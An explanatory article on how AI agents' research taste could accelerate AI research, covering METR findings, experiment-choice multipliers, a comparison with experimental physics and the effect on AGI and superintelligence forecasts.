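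METR saw no evidence that a lack of computing power, data or better algorithms would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

Choosing better experiments produces more progress with the same chips. In the worked example, suppose the 20 days that AI didn't shorten were spent waiting for experiments to run. A researcher with a multiplier of 2.3 would cut that wait to 8.7 days. The project would then take 16.7 days instead of 28, making it six times faster than without AI. Agents can also think longer before each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 do this, its multiplier rose by 38% and its cost by 53%, though the gain could have been chance.

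Poor choices use up the savings. In TasteVal, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by luck, then ignored any smaller improvement. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. METR ran into the same problem in July, when it had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best model, Opus 4.8, achieved a real gain of about 1.5% with a budget of up to $10,000. Human contributors had needed roughly $2,500 worth of work for each 1%, so the same money might have bought about 4%. (Opus 5.5 would probably do better, judging by its TasteVal score.)

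### AI research compared with physics

AI research is still a much easier field to automate than experimental physics.

| | AI research | Experimental physics |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Minutes to hours for a small model, weeks or months for a large one | Hours on an automated optics bench, years for a new accelerator |
| Cost of a trial | About $100 for a small experiment, millions of dollars for a large one | Little on existing equipment, billions of dollars for a new accelerator |
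| Clarity of the score | Clear for prediction error or a benchmark, unclear for general intelligence | Clear when rival theories predict measurably different results |

An AI agent doing AI research can make hundreds of mistakes in the time a particle physicist takes to get one result. Its experiments also run on computers, so it doesn't need a robot to set up equipment.

Results can be easier to score in physics than in AI research. If a measurement contradicts a theory, the theory or the experiment has a problem. But when a new training method raises a benchmark score, the model may be more intelligent or only better at that benchmark. An automated search would try far more methods than people do, so it would also find more that raise the score without improving anything else.

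### What follows for forecasts of AGI

People who think AGI needs a breakthrough usually expect it later than people who don't. Automated research could bring their forecasts closer together. Suppose a sceptic expects the breakthrough to take 20 years at the old pace of research, while a defender of scaling expects AGI after five years of ordinary progress. If AI doubles the pace of both, their forecasts fall to 10 years and 2.5. At 3.6 times the old pace, they fall to 5.6 years and 1.4, which shrinks the gap between them from 15 years to about four.

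This works only if AI speeds up the search for new ideas as well as the engineering. If it doubles the speed of the engineering alone, the defender's forecast falls to 2.5 years while the sceptic's stays at 20, which widens the gap between them.

Hassabis thinks AGI may need new breakthroughs but still expects it soon. *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling* (Kantrowitz, 2025) records him saying in May 2025 that AGI might require one or two more breakthroughs. Observer reported that in February 2026 he put AGI five to eight years away, and Kanchwala reported later that year that he had shortened this to two or three.

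Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into the AI Futures Model, whose forecasts are very sensitive to how fast AI's research taste improves. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raised the probability that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, from 51% to 88%. They describe this as a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the trend continues and that AI gets better at choosing problems as fast as it gets better at choosing experiments. A sceptic would dispute the second assumption.

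They also applied Tom Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI progress could sustain itself. For that to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must increase research effort by about 17%, but Cunningham and colleagues had estimated an increase of only about 9%. Adding the gains from better-chosen experiments was enough to sustain progress under most of their assumptions, provided that AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress sustained itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

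The result therefore depends on nearly full automation, which no laboratory has reached. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.
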